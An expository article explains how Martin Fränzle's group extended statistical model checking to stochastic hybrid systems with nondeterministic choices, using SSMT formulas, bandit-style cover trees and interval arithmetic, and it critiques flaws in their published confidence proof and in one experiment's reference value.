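# Martin Fränzle on statistical model checking of stochastic hybrid systems with nondeterminism

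## What problem were Fränzle and his colleagues trying to solve?

Statistical model checking estimates how likely a system is to do something, such as overheat or collide, by simulating a mathematical model of the system many times and counting how often it happens. Engineers use it when a model is too large for a complete analysis. The technique needs a probability for every event in the model, but for some events nobody has one. For example, a design team may not have decided how a controller will behave in some situation, or a distance sensor may err by up to a metre without anyone knowing how its errors are spread over that range.

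Martin Fränzle, a computer scientist at the University of Oldenburg in Germany, worked on this difficulty with Christian Ellen and Sebastian Gerwinn of OFFIS, a computing research institute in the same city. He works on verifying systems in which digital controllers act on physical processes. He has held his professorship since October 2004, according to the university's short biography, *Prof Dr Martin Fränzle*. He is also a member of OFFIS and, according to the institute, led its transport division until December 2021.

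### A cooling controller with two kinds of choice

The group explained its problem with a toy model of a cooling device. *Confidence Bounds for Statistical Model Checking of Probabilistic Hybrid Systems* (Ellen, Gerwinn and Fränzle, 2012) introduced the model. *Statistical model checking for stochastic hybrid systems involving nondeterminism over continuous domains* (Ellen, Gerwinn and Fränzle, 2014), the journal article that is their fullest treatment of the subject, used it again. The device has two states, "cooling", in which the temperature falls steadily, and "not cooling", in which it rises. Each transition between the states has a condition on the temperature. Because the model combines discrete switching, continuous change over time and random events, it is a stochastic hybrid system.

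Between 80 and 90 degrees, the device can take either of two transitions, t1 or t2. If it takes t1, it moves to "not cooling" with a probability of 94% and stays in "cooling" with a probability of 6%. The model specifies these probabilities but not how often the device takes t1 rather than t2. The analyst wants to know how likely the temperature is to pass 115 degrees within a given time.

So the controller contains a random choice (what happens after t1) and a nondeterministic one (whether t1 happens at all). A nondeterministic choice has no odds, not even equal ones, so the analysis has to allow for every way of settling it. The result is a range of probabilities, and for a safety question the upper end is the one that matters. Ellen and colleagues kept such choices in a model so that designers could check requirements early, when most parts of a system are still undefined and checking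 can save a good deal of money. A nondeterministic component can stand in for whatever the designers have not decided, and the analysis then gives a pessimistic estimate that covers all the designs still open.

Plain simulation cannot do this, because a simulator that reaches 85 degrees has to take one transition or the other, and the model doesn't specify which. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that many tools pick at random with equal odds.

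In an invented example, a system must perform one of two actions. One fails 1% of the time and the other 20%, and the model does not specify which action the system will perform. A simulator that chooses between them by coin toss will report a failure rate of about 10.5%. That figure is correct if the system also chooses by coin toss, but if it always performs the worse action, the true rate is 20%, and nothing in the output shows the error. More runs do not help, since they only bring the estimate closer to 10.5%.

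With a single choice between two actions, one can simulate each action separately and keep the higher figure. But ten two-way choices in a row allow 1,024 sequences, and a coin-tossing simulator follows any particular one only about once in a thousand runs. If the choice is a number from a continuous range, such as the sensor's error, the options can't all be listed. D'Argenio and colleagues try out many ways of choosing, picked at random. Each one shows that the worst case is at least that bad, but the search can't show that it is no worse, because it may have missed the most harmful way of choosing. They regard this as a basic limit of sampling a model from outside, which only deeper insight into the model could overcome. Ellen and colleagues start from such insight by requiring the model as an explicit formula, whose structure their algorithm can use.

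### Certainty, findings or an interval

Exhaustive verification examines every behaviour that a model allows. When it finishes, the answer is certain for the model, but it may be wrong for the machine if the model misdescribes it. Bulychev, David and colleagues (2011), in *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking*, mention that symbolic methods had verified systems with more than 10²⁰ reachable states. Still, the number of states tends to multiply with each component that engineers add, and many realistic models are too large to verify this way.

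Testing shows only how a system behaves in the runs that someone tried. A failure in one of them proves that the system can fail. But if a hundred runs produce no failure, the tester can't estimate how often other runs would fail unless the hundred were chosen by a method that allows such an estimate.

Statistical model checking draws runs at random according to the model's own probabilities. The proportion of runs that fail is then an estimate of the failure probability, and the analyst can put an interval around it with a stated confidence. A variant described by Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, uses the runs to test a hypothesis, for instance that the probability lies below some threshold. Bulychev and colleagues call the technique a trade-off between testing and formal verification, and Quilbeuf, Barbier and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical Model Checking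 Applied on Perception and Decision-making Systems for Autonomous Driving*, describe it as an intermediate between testing and exhaustive verification. Fränzle, however, writes in *Curriculum Vitae* that statistical methods have "complemented" the exhaustive ones, which suggests a second tool more than a compromise.

A 95% confidence level describes the procedure rather than any single interval. If the procedure were repeated many times, at least 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value, but any one of them might not. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a procedure sound only if it achieves its stated confidence level whatever the true probability is, and they found that many existing tools do not. The usual cause is a textbook approximation that works on average but produces too many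 wrong intervals for certain true values, often those close to 0 or 1. This matters to safety analysts because they hope for failure probabilities close to 0.

A sound alternative rests on an inequality that fixes the number of runs in advance. To get within ε of the true probability, with an error probability of at most δ, it is enough to take

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05) this comes to 18,445 runs. Raising the confidence to 99.9% roughly doubles the number, to about 38,000. Narrowing the margin to a tenth of a point multiplies it by a hundred, to more than 1.8 million. The size of the model does not appear in the formula at all, which is the great attraction of the method.

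The error probability δ covers only bad luck in the sampling, not the choices without probabilities. In the invented example, 18,445 coin-tossing runs would most likely give an interval of about 9.5% to 11.5%, which is valid for the coin-tossing system but well below 20%.

### The system as a formula

Fränzle's group states the problem formally in the language of stochastic satisfiability modulo theories (SSMT). It builds on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), where a solver looks for values that make true a formula combining logical conditions with arithmetic. For the cooling device, a solution would be a course of temperatures that obeys the device's rules and ends above 115 degrees.

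SSMT puts a list of variables in front of such a formula φ and attaches a quantifier to each, which settles how the variable gets its value. The formula then has a number in place of a yes or no. This number is the probability of satisfaction, P, and its definition works from left to right through the list:

- When no listed variables remain, P is 1 if some assignment satisfies φ and 0 if none does.
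- For ∃x, P is the maximum, over all values of x, of the probability of satisfaction of the rest.
- For ∀x, P is the minimum over all values of x.
- For a randomized quantifier, which the papers print as an upside-down R, P is the average over x. If x has finitely many values, this is the sum of P(x) times the value of the rest; if x is continuous, it is the corresponding integral, with a probability density in place of P(x).

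The odds of a random variable may depend on variables further to the left, so that different transitions can have different success rates.

In the invented example, φ would be the statement "the system fails". The value is 0.20 with ∃ in front of the choice of action, 0.01 with ∀, and 0.105 with a randomized quantifier with even odds. The coin-tossing simulator in effect replaces the original quantifier with the randomized one, so it estimates a different probability from the one asked for.

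The quantifier ∃, which a logician reads as "there is", stands for the pessimistic view here because φ describes the accident, so the choice that makes φ most probable is the most dangerous one. Ellen and colleagues therefore read the ∃ in the cooling example as a pessimistic choice with respect to overheating. If they had written a formula for the device staying cool, the worst case would have been the minimum probability, and they would have needed ∀.

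The order of the quantifiers also matters. Suppose a player calls heads or tails, someone tosses a coin, and φ is true when the call matches the toss. If the player's ∃ comes first, the best achievable value is 0.5. If the coin's quantifier comes first, the player has already seen the result and the value is 1. The order in an SSMT formula therefore shows what is known when each choice is made, and an analyst who gets it wrong can make a safe system look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe.

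Ellen and colleagues turn the cooling device into such a formula by "unrolling" it for a fixed number of steps k, a procedure known as bounded model checking. One part of φ requires the device to start in its initial state, here "cooling". For each step from 1 to k, another part links the values before a transition to the values after it. The last part requires the device to have reached the target, a temperature above 115 degrees, at step k. If the device reaches the target sooner, the formula keeps all values fixed from then on, so that early overheating also counts.

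Each step brings two new variables into the list. The first, tr, carries an ∃ and selects a transition. The second, pc, is random and selects the outcome, with odds that depend on tr. For a single step the whole problem reads

P = max over t of [ sum over c of P(c | t) · P(φ(t, c)) ],

where t stands for a transition and c for its outcome. For t1 the sum has two terms: 0.94 times the value that follows if the device stops cooling, plus 0.06 times the value that follows if it carries on. The same sum for t2 gives a second number, and the larger of the two is the answer. With two steps the second tr stands to the right of the first pc, so the second choice may react to how the first one turned out.

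This encoding treats time as continuous, so the device can stay in a state for any length of time within a range that the formula sets. It limits the device to k switches, so the result does not cover an accident that needs k + 1.

### From an exact solver to sampling

Fränzle, Holger Hermanns and Tino Teige introduced SSMT in 2008 by combining SMT with an older formalism, stochastic propositional satisfiability, whose variables can only be true or false but may be random. Teige, Andreas Eggers and Fränzle then developed a solver, SiSAT, and applied it to networked automation systems in a 2011 paper.

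SiSAT searches a tree in which each level represents a quantified variable and each branch represents one of that variable's values. A path from the root to a leaf fixes all these variables and leaves an ordinary SMT problem. The solver solves the problems at the leaves and combines the results on the way back up by taking maximums, minimums and averages. It skips branches that cannot change the answer, and it stops early once the probability is sure to exceed a threshold of interest. Its answers are certain, and memory is not a major obstacle because it explores one path at a time.

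The main obstacle is running time, because in the worst case the number of leaves grows exponentially with the number of quantified variables, and each unrolled step adds two variables. If every step offered two transitions with two outcomes each, there would be 4 leaves after one step, 65,536 after eight, and more than a trillion after twenty, each with an SMT problem to solve. A variable that ranges over a continuum is a further obstacle, because it has infinitely many branches.

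Statistical methods avoid the tree, but according to the 2012 paper by Ellen and colleagues, the existing ones worked only where every open choice was random. That same year, Henriques, Martins, Zuliani, Platzer and Clarke addressed this restriction by using reinforcement learning to find a good way of making the nondeterministic choices and then simulating the system under it. Their method applied to every Markov decision process, the standard finite model with random and nondeterministic choices. However, Hartmanns and Timmer (2013), in *On-the-fly Confluence Detection for SMC*, observed that it gave no error bounds and only converged to the right result in the long run. Anyone who stopped it early could not tell how far off the result was.

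In 2012, Ellen, Gerwinn and Fränzle supplied error bounds. They kept the SSMT formula and its tree, but sampled the random variables instead of going through all their values, and carried confidence intervals from the leaves up to the root. Their definition still limited every variable to a finite set of values. The 2014 article removed that limit using an algorithm from noisy optimization theory, which allowed choices such as a sensor error anywhere within a range. In exchange, the group gave up SiSAT's certainty, because the resulting interval may miss the true value with a probability that the user sets beforehand.

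## How does the method handle choices that have no probabilities?

The method samples only the random choices and searches over the rest. Choices from a continuous range need a different search algorithm than choices among a few options, and the model must also meet a stricter requirement.

### A finite list of options

The 2012 algorithm works on the same kind of tree as SiSAT, but it cuts the tree off above the last block of random variables. Below the cut, it draws values for these variables according to their probabilities. For each draw, an SMT solver checks whether the formula can be satisfied, and the result is 1 if it can and 0 if it can't. If nondeterministic choices follow the last random variable, SiSAT resolves them exactly within each draw. Each leaf of the shortened tree therefore represents one way of fixing the earlier variables, and its value is the average of the results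 from its draws.

Hoeffding's inequality, which also lies behind the sample-size formula above, turns this average into an interval. After m draws, the true probability at the leaf lies within

w = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

of the average, with an error probability of at most δ. The algorithm then passes the ends of the intervals up the tree. At an ∃ it takes the largest of the lower bounds and the largest of the upper bounds, and at a ∀ the smallest of each. At a randomized quantifier it adds up the bounds, weighted by the probabilities of the branches.

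Suppose that 1,000 draws for each of the two actions in the invented system give averages of exactly 1% and 20%, their true failure rates. For 95% confidence at the root, each leaf may have an error probability of 2.5%, which makes w about 4.7 percentage points. The intervals are then 0 to 5.7% and 15.3% to 24.7%. The maximum rule gives the second interval for the whole system, which contains the true worst case of 20% that the coin-tossing simulator missed.

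The error probabilities have to be added up because a single wrong interval at any leaf can make the result at the root wrong. With three options, as Ellen and colleagues calculate, each leaf may have an error probability of only a third of the permitted 5%. The margin grows slowly as δ shrinks, since δ enters the formula through a logarithm. Ten two-way choices in a row give 1,024 leaves, and with 1,000 draws at each one the margin grows only from 4.3 to 7.3 percentage points. The draws take most of the computation, because there would be more than a million of them, each with an SMT problem to solve.

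So the algorithm has to choose where to sample. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide a limited number of plays between trying the machines and playing the best one so far. The algorithm follows a well-known rule for this problem and takes the branch with the highest upper bound at each ∃. A branch can have a high upper bound because it often leads to failure or because it has had few draws, and more draws are useful in both cases. In the example, the safer action's upper bound of 5.7% is far below the other action's lower bound, so the algorithm takes its further draws from the dangerous action. At a ∀ it looks for the lowest bound instead.

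Random variables may also appear above the cut. The algorithm picks their branches at random, using either the model's own probabilities or probabilities adjusted to favour branches whose intervals are still wide. If the SMT solver proves that no path through a branch satisfies the formula, the branch's bound drops to 0 without further sampling. The run ends when the interval at the root is narrow enough or when one of its ends crosses a threshold that matters to the analyst.

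### From a list to a continuous range

When a choice has a continuous range, such as the distance sensor's error, no algorithm can sample all of the infinitely many branches, and each leaf's share of the permitted error probability would be zero. Sampling a thousand error values thoroughly gives no information about the values between them unless there is a limit on how quickly the failure probability can change as the error changes. Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2010) note in *X-Armed Bandits* that with a continuum of options and no assumption about the payoffs, no strategy can succeed on every problem. Gao (2017), in *Verification of Stochastic Systems by Stochastic Satisfiability Modulo Theories with Continuous Domain*, calls the restriction to finite ranges a major limitation of existing SSMT solvers.

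The 2014 article builds on hierarchical optimistic optimization (HOO), an algorithm by Bubeck and colleagues. HOO looks for the maximum of a function that can only be observed with noise, here the failure probability as a function of a choice x. It splits the range of x into halves, then splits the halves again, and so on. This produces a cover tree, whose branches are nested regions rather than single values of x. Each region has an upper bound on the failure probability anywhere inside it.

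In every round, HOO starts at the root and keeps moving to the half with the higher bound until it comes to a region that it has not visited before. There it picks a value of x, draws one random outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1 (for a safety question, 1 if the system fails). It then recalculates the bound of each region as

U = average + √(2 log n / T) + νρ^h.

The average covers all rewards received so far within the region. T is the number of these rewards, and n is the number of rounds over the whole range. The square root allows for bad luck in the draws and shrinks as T grows. The last term allows for the values of x that HOO has not tried. The depth of the region in the tree is h (0 at the root), and ρ is the factor by which regions shrink at each level, for example 0.5. ν is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the function can change. The product νρ^h is the most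 that the failure probability is assumed to vary within the region.

A second rule combines this bound with those of the two halves:

B = min{ U, max(B of the left half, B of the right half) }.

The highest point of a region lies in one of its halves, so the larger of the two halves' bounds is also valid for the whole region. U is valid too, and HOO uses the smaller of these two bounds as the region's B. Unvisited regions have B = ∞, so HOO visits them before going deeper into their neighbours.

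Ellen and colleagues demonstrate this on a small problem. The choice x lies between −5 and 5, and y is a random number from a normal distribution with mean x and variance 20 + x². The task is to find the highest possible probability that x² + y² ≤ 10. Direct calculation gives about 0.52, at x = 0. HOO searches for this maximum by sampling, with ν = 10 and ρ = 0.5 in this example.

In the first round neither half has been visited, and a coin toss selects the left one, [−5, 0]. HOO takes its midpoint, x = −2.5, and draws y = 0.45. Since 6.25 + 0.2 is less than 10, the reward is 1. The square-root term is 0 because the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the bounds are 1 + 10 = 11 for the whole range and 1 + 5 = 6 for the left half. The right half still has an infinite bound, so HOO visits it next. If the reward there is 0, the bounds become 7.18 for the left half and 6.18 for the right. The root's own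 U is then 11.33, but its B falls to 7.18, the larger of the two halves' bounds. HOO therefore returns to the left half in the third round.

A bound of 11 on a probability is useless, and most of it comes from the assumed ν. The allowance νρ^h falls below 0.1 only after seven successive splits. A smaller ν would speed this up, but if it is too small, the bounds can exclude the true maximum. The analyst has to choose ν without knowing the function. In this example, no constant would be right for the whole range, because the curve becomes vertical where it reaches zero, at x ≈ ±3.16. HOO can handle this because it needs a strict limit only around the maximum.

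Bubeck and colleagues say that setting these parameters is critical and may be difficult, and they left an automatic method to future work. *Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness* (2026) presents one such method, an algorithm called POO, as nearly as good as the best algorithms that are given the smoothness in advance. POO's guarantee is about how close the recommended x comes to the maximum, but a safety analyst also needs an interval for the maximum itself.

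### Intervals in place of an assumed constant

Ellen and colleagues changed HOO mainly by replacing νρ^h with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of values and returns a range certain to contain every possible result. For instance, if x lies in [−5, 0], then x² lies in [0, 25].

For the draw y = 0.45 and the region [−5, 0], the sum x² + y² lies between 0.2 and 25.2. Some values of x meet the condition and others do not, so the reward may be anything from 0 to 1. After one more split, the sum in the region [−2.5, 0] lies between 0.2 and 6.5, so every x there meets the condition. A single draw has thus determined the result for infinitely many values of x. For the same draw, no x in [−5, −3.75] meets the condition.

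The distribution of y depends on x, so values of y drawn for x = −2.5 do not follow the right distribution for x = −1. To use each draw for the whole region, the method relies on importance sampling. It draws y from a substitute distribution that doesn't involve x and multiplies the result by a weight, the true probability density of y divided by the substitute one. Ellen and colleagues chose the uniform distribution as the substitute, which requires y to have a bounded range. Interval arithmetic then has to enclose the product of reward and weight, and the weight still varies with x.

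In the example, suppose the algorithm draws y uniformly between −5 and 5, a range that includes every y that can meet the condition. For y = 0.45, the weighted reward lies between 0 and 0.89 over the region [−5, 0], and between 0.63 and 0.89 over [−2.5, 0]. The exact range over the second region is 0.66 to 0.89. Interval arithmetic handles each occurrence of x separately, so its bounds are correct but tend to be somewhat too wide.

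The algorithm averages the lower ends and the upper ends of these ranges separately. It then widens the interval between the two averages on both sides by a margin for unlucky draws, proportional to the full width of the range that the weighted rewards could take. This gives each region a lower and an upper bound, and more draws or further splitting can narrow the interval between them.

The upper bound is deliberately pessimistic. It uses the worst x in the region for each draw, and that x may differ between draws, whereas a real system would have to use the same x for every draw. The average of these worst cases can't be smaller than the worst average for any single x, so the bound is safe, and the excess disappears as the regions get smaller. Even without any draws, interval arithmetic limits the probability in the example to about 0.89, whereas HOO's first bound was 11.

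The method needs the conditions and the probability densities as explicit formulas. Ellen and colleagues admit that this assumption is much more restrictive than knowing a Lipschitz constant. A simulator returns one outcome for one value of x, so its output doesn't show what would have happened for every other x in the region. If part of a system exists only as an executable program, someone has to write a formula for it before the method applies.

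Musavi, Sun and colleagues (2019) made the opposite trade-off in *Verification and Parameter Synthesis for Stochastic Systems using Optimistic Optimization*. Their tool HooVer is also based on HOO and keeps two assumed smoothness parameters, but the user has to supply only a simulator, a short Python program that produces a random next state. HooVer handles a simpler problem, in which the choice without probabilities is the starting state or a fixed parameter. Everything after that choice is random, so the calculation takes one maximum over one average, whereas in the cooling device such a choice comes up again at each step.

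### Several choices in a row

For a longer list of quantifiers, the 2014 algorithm nests cover trees. Suppose the cooling device's thermometer may be off by up to 2 degrees either way, with unknown probabilities. The device then takes transition t1 or t2, after which the temperature rises at a random rate between 0.5 and 1.5 degrees per minute. The formula begins with ∃ for the thermometer error, ∃ for the transition and a randomized quantifier for the rate.

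The tree for the thermometer error starts as a single region, [−2, 2]. Below it is a tree for the transition, with two fixed branches, and below each branch is a tree for the rate, which also starts as a single region. Any bound in the lower trees must hold for every thermometer error in the region above. Each round then follows the same steps.

1. **Choosing a path.** The algorithm walks from the top to the bottom. At an ∃ it takes the branch with the highest upper bound, at a ∀ the one with the lowest lower bound, and it breaks ties at random. In the tree of a random variable it picks either half with equal odds. The path ends with one region, or one option, for each variable.

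2. **Splitting.** Of the continuous regions on the path, the algorithm halves the widest. Here this is the thermometer error, with a width of 4 against 1 for the rate. Both halves, [−2, 0] and [0, 2], receive a copy of all the trees below. The copies keep the ranges that interval arithmetic has established, since these remain valid for a smaller region, but they lose their samples, because using one sample in two places would make the results dependent on each other.

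3. **Drawing.** The algorithm draws a rate uniformly from its region on the path. It multiplies the outcome by the importance weight, which is the true density at that rate times the width of the region. The thermometer error stays in the formula as a symbol.

4. **Updating.** From the bottom of the path to the top, the algorithm recalculates each node's interval as the average plus or minus S · √( ln(1/δ) / (2T) ), where S is the width of the range that the samples can take and T is their number. It compares this interval with the one that follows from the node's children and keeps the overlap. The interval from the children is their maximum at an ∃, their minimum at a ∀ and their sum at a random variable, where each half contributes its own part of the average.

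The algorithm chooses which range to split by width alone, so its choice depends on the units. If the analyst had written the rate in degrees per hour, its range would have been 60 wide, and the algorithm would have split it many times before splitting the range of the thermometer error. Changing the units doesn't make the bounds invalid, but it can waste a lot of computation.

The 2014 algorithm also handles the error probability differently from its predecessors. HOO's margin corresponds to an error probability of n⁻⁴, which changes every round, so HOO has to recalculate all the bounds in its tree each time. Its total running time therefore grows with the square of the number of rounds. Ellen and colleagues fix the error probability δ at the start and update only the nodes on the chosen path. At a maximum or minimum, they give both children the parent's δ, whereas in 2012 they divided it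 among the branches. Where a random variable's range is split into two halves, they divide the confidence according to the number of samples in each half.

An analyst will usually want to check the interval repeatedly and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. But each check is another chance to see a wrong interval, and someone who checks a 95% interval 10,000 times is likely to see one. The algorithm corrects for this by setting δ = Δ/N, where Δ is the error probability permitted for the whole run and N is the maximum number of rounds the analyst will allow. The error probabilities of the individual rounds then add up to at most Δ.

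With Δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, each round is allowed an error probability of 5 in a million. This makes the sampling margin roughly twice as large as with a single check at the end, and reducing it to the same size takes about four times as many draws.

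## Does the confidence guarantee hold, and what did the experiments show?

According to Theorem 1 of the 2014 article by Ellen and colleagues, the interval at the root of the tree contains the true probability of satisfaction with probability at least 1 − δ, if the analyst fixes the number of rounds in advance. The published proof does not establish this, because one step is false and another leaves out part of the error. The publisher's page for the article shows no erratum. These flaws can be fixed with only a moderate loss of precision.

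### The proof, step by step

The proof works upwards from a single region of a cover tree, whose interval Lemma 1 derives using interval arithmetic and Hoeffding's inequality. The lemma is correct for each end of the interval separately. But each end may be wrong with probability δ, so the whole interval may be wrong with probability up to 2δ. The article gives the confidence of this interval as 1 − 2δ, yet Theorem 1 has 1 − δ. The usual remedy, which also appears in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024), is to allow each end an error probability of δ/2, so that ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ) in the margin.

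Lemma 3 concerns the upper bound on a maximum. The algorithm takes the largest of the options' upper bounds, which can be too low only if the upper bound of the most dangerous option is too low. The probability of that is at most δ, however many other options there are. So the lemma is true, although its printed proof contains a slip and, read literally, arrives at the opposite result.

Lemma 2 makes the same claim for the lower bound, and it is false. Suppose two options both fail 20% of the time, the analyst estimates them independently, and each lower bound has a 5% chance of lying above 20%. The larger bound lies above 20% whenever either of them does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%. With ten equal options, the probability is 40%. The proof treats the option with the largest lower bound as if it had been chosen before sampling. But the samples determine which option that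 is, and an option is more likely to have the largest bound when chance has raised its estimate.

Actual runs may do better than this, because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. For an option that fails half the time, a lower bound from 1,000 draws at δ = 0.05 is too high in only about 0.7% of cases. But with ten such options, the chance that at least one bound is too high is already about 7%, and a cover tree can have thousands of regions. Interval arithmetic widens the bounds, which gives some further protection, but this protection shrinks as the regions get smaller.

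For a single maximum over failure probabilities, the safety analyst needs the upper bound, and taking the largest upper bound is sound. A lower bound that is too high could still lead someone to reject an acceptable design. For a minimum, the lower bound is reliable, but the upper bound is too low too often. A formula that alternates between maxima and minima passes both kinds of error up the tree, so neither of its bounds is reliable. HOO, as Bubeck and colleagues designed it, doesn't have this problem because it keeps only upper bounds on a maximum.

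The algorithm keeps the overlap of a node's own interval and the one from its children, and the proof also wrongly assigns this overlap the same confidence level as each interval. If each interval misses the true value 5% of the time, and they miss on different occasions, the overlap misses it 10% of the time. The error can grow this way at every level. But for the upper bound on a maximum, the errors add up only along the branch that leads to the most dangerous choice. A branch with ten splits has eleven nodes, so the error there is at most 11δ.

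Lemma 4 covers the sum of two intervals, which the algorithm needs when it has split the range of a random variable. As printed, the lemma multiplies the two error probabilities to get δ, the error probability of the sum. Two intervals that are each wrong 22.4% of the time would then give a sum that is wrong only 5% of the time, but the real figure can be close to 40%. The appendix has no proof of this lemma. Algorithm 2, which computes the bounds, multiplies the confidence levels instead, which is correct for independent samples. With equal numbers of samples, it requires about 97.5% confidence for each half to reach 95% for the sum, since 0.975 × 0.975 is about 0.95.

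### The repair

The remedy is to divide the permitted error probability among the leaves, as Ellen and colleagues did in 2012. If all the intervals are correct at once, their maxima, minima, weighted sums and overlaps are also correct, so the proof needs no special lemma for any of them.

The same division works for the nodes of the 2014 trees. With 1,000 nodes and δ = 0.05, each node may have an error probability of 0.00005, and the Hoeffding margin grows by a factor of

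√( ln 20,000 / ln 20 ) ≈ 1.8.

The algorithm creates nodes as it runs, so the analyst has to set a limit on their number beforehand. The limit can be generous, since even a limit of a million nodes would widen the margin only by a factor of 2.4.

However, the 2012 paper also has a gap, because its error calculation doesn't account for the algorithm checking the interval repeatedly to decide when to stop. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this kind of mistake in most of the published methods they examined, and concluded that it invalidates the proofs of correctness. Those methods estimate unknown transition probabilities, compute an interval for the result and sample again if the interval is too wide, using the full error probability again each time. The researchers compare this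 to repeating an experiment until the result looks right. In their counterexample, the interval is certain to exclude the true value at some point if sampling continues long enough.

The 2014 article accounts for repeated checks by dividing the error probability by the maximum number of rounds. This also covers the problem that Hoeffding's inequality requires a number of draws that doesn't depend on the results, whereas the algorithm uses earlier results to decide where to draw next. However, the article doesn't account for there being many nodes. The 2012 paper accounts for many leaves, but only for a single check.

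A sound version has to allow for both the number of rounds and the number of nodes. With 10,000 rounds, 1,000 nodes and two ends to each interval, an overall error probability of 5% leaves 2.5 in a billion for each bound. Because the 2014 margin already includes the number of rounds, the full correction makes it only about 1.3 times as wide, and about 60% more draws would bring it back to its original width.

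Confidence sequences, which are series of intervals that all hold simultaneously throughout a run, may reduce the number of samples needed. Successive estimates share most of their samples, so their errors tend to coincide, and a method that accounts for this needs to widen its intervals less than one that adds up the errors of all the rounds. Kueffner and colleagues combined confidence sequences with other improvements and reduced the number of samples by a factor of 50 on average compared with the previous best methods. Their tool works on models with finitely many states and doesn't handle nested cover trees, but the statistical part could in principle replace the division by the number of rounds.

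### Sampling against exact solving

The 2012 experiments compared sampling with SiSAT, the group's exact solver. Ellen and colleagues generated random logical formulas with 24 variables and 20 clauses and prefixed them with two different lists of quantifiers. One list had two choice variables, and the rest were random. The other had eight groups, each with two choice variables and one random variable. For each list, they averaged the results over 16 formulas and counted how many SMT problems each method had to solve.

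When most variables were random, sampling had to solve far fewer SMT problems than SiSAT, because nearly every path through the tree contributes to the answer and SiSAT can skip little. The number of samples needed depends on the desired width of the interval and hardly at all on the number of random variables. SiSAT did better when most variables were choices, because a few paths that satisfy the formula can determine a maximum and the solver's deductions removed much of the rest of the tree.

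The comparison has a narrow basis. The formulas come from a generator of random logic puzzles and don't describe hybrid systems. The count leaves out time spent on anything other than SMT problems, as well as repeated draws whose answers the program had stored. Sampling also gives a 95% interval rather than the certain answer that SiSAT gives. Still, the result is what one would expect from the two methods, and it gives an engineer a usable rule for choosing between them.

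The group also ran the cooling device for eight steps, with 100 repetitions. The number of SMT problems did not change with the confidence level, because the solver ruled out so many branches that the interval was certain to be correct by the time it was narrow enough. Since the result came mostly from logical deduction, the test provides little evidence about the quality of the sampling.

### Problems with known answers

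Ellen and colleagues again used the small problem of maximising the probability that x² + y² ≤ 10 to compare the 2014 algorithm with an even grid over x and y. Interval arithmetic gives guaranteed bounds in each grid cell, and a finer grid gives tighter ones. Averaged over 60 runs, the algorithm's statistical intervals were consistently narrower than the grid's for the same number of evaluations.

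Part of this advantage may come from the way they counted. They included the work for every coarser grid in the grid's total, reasoning that an analyst who wants more accuracy has to evaluate the whole range again. If each refinement doubles the number of divisions in both directions, the earlier grids add only about a third to the work for the final grid. If each refinement adds one division in both directions, the total for a 30 by 30 grid is more than ten times the work for that grid alone.

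More importantly, the new algorithm both samples y and splits the range of x most finely where the maximum seems to be, whereas the grid does neither, so the experiment can't separate the effect of sampling from that of adaptive splitting. Halving a sampling margin takes four times as many draws, just as halving the cell width of a two-dimensional grid takes four times as many cells. Sampling therefore has no obvious long-run advantage on such a small problem, and much of the gain may come from the splitting. A comparison with a grid that refined only its most promising cells, without sampling, would have helped separate the two effects.

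The group used the same problem to test the effect of assuming too large a Lipschitz constant. They added an artificial allowance, proportional to the size of each region, to the bounds from interval arithmetic. Averaged over ten runs, even a slight overestimate made the intervals much wider after 5,000 rounds. This supports the decision not to assume a constant, though the test didn't compare the algorithm with ordinary HOO using a good constant.

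None of these tests checks Theorem 1 directly. The true maximum of the small problem is known, so the group could have counted how many of the 60 intervals missed it, but they reported only the intervals' average width.

The hardest test was a two-step control problem. A controller picks U₀, a random disturbance produces the state X₁, the controller sees X₁ and picks U₁, and a second disturbance produces X₂. The aim is to minimise the expected sum of the squares of all four quantities, so the algorithm here estimates an expected value instead of a probability. After 70,000 iterations the interval had narrowed around the reference value, but Ellen and colleagues describe the convergence as rather slow.

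That reference value is wrong. The article sets all matrices in the model to the identity, which in one dimension means that every coefficient is 1. With a start at 0 and disturbances of mean 0 and variance 1, the states are

X₁ = U₀ + ε₁ and X₂ = X₁ + U₁ + ε₂.

Once X₁ is known, the part of the expected cost that U₁ can still influence, including the second disturbance, is

U₁² + (X₁ + U₁)² + 1.

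The article gives U₁ = −X₁ as the best control, which brings the next state back to 0 on average and makes this expression X₁² + 1. But the expression also includes a penalty for the control itself, and its minimum is X₁²/2 + 1, at U₁ = −X₁/2. The best first control is 0, so X₁² averages 1, and the total expected cost is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, rather than the printed optimum of 3.

The line marking the true value in the group's plot is therefore 20% too high. A correct algorithm could produce an interval wide enough to contain both the plotted value and the correct one, but the interval's position around 3 is not evidence that the algorithm is correct. The article also reports that the algorithm sampled most often near the supposedly optimal control −X₁. Since −X₁/2 has the same sign and is close to −X₁ when X₁ is small, a broad concentration of samples there can't confirm that the algorithm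 had found the optimum.

### Changing lanes on an expressway

The most practical example came from the car-parts manufacturer DENSO. A car drives in the right lane of an expressway towards a vehicle that has almost stopped, while another car approaches very fast from behind in the next lane. The car can stay in its lane or change lanes, and either choice may end in a collision. If it changes lanes, the driver behind reacts after a random delay and brakes with a random force. Ellen and colleagues assumed a probability distribution for both. The car's measurements of positions and speeds may also be wrong by a bounded amount, and the probabilities of these errors are unknown.

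To compare the two options, the group gave each collision a severity score, the difference between the two speeds multiplied by the higher speed. A collision between vehicles travelling at 50 and 100 km/h scores 50 × 100 = 5,000, and one at 50 and 51 km/h scores 51. The formula represents the minimum, over all distances to the two vehicles, of the probability that one option has a lower score than the other whatever the sensor errors are. An option that is "safer" in this sense may still result in a collision, though a less severe one.

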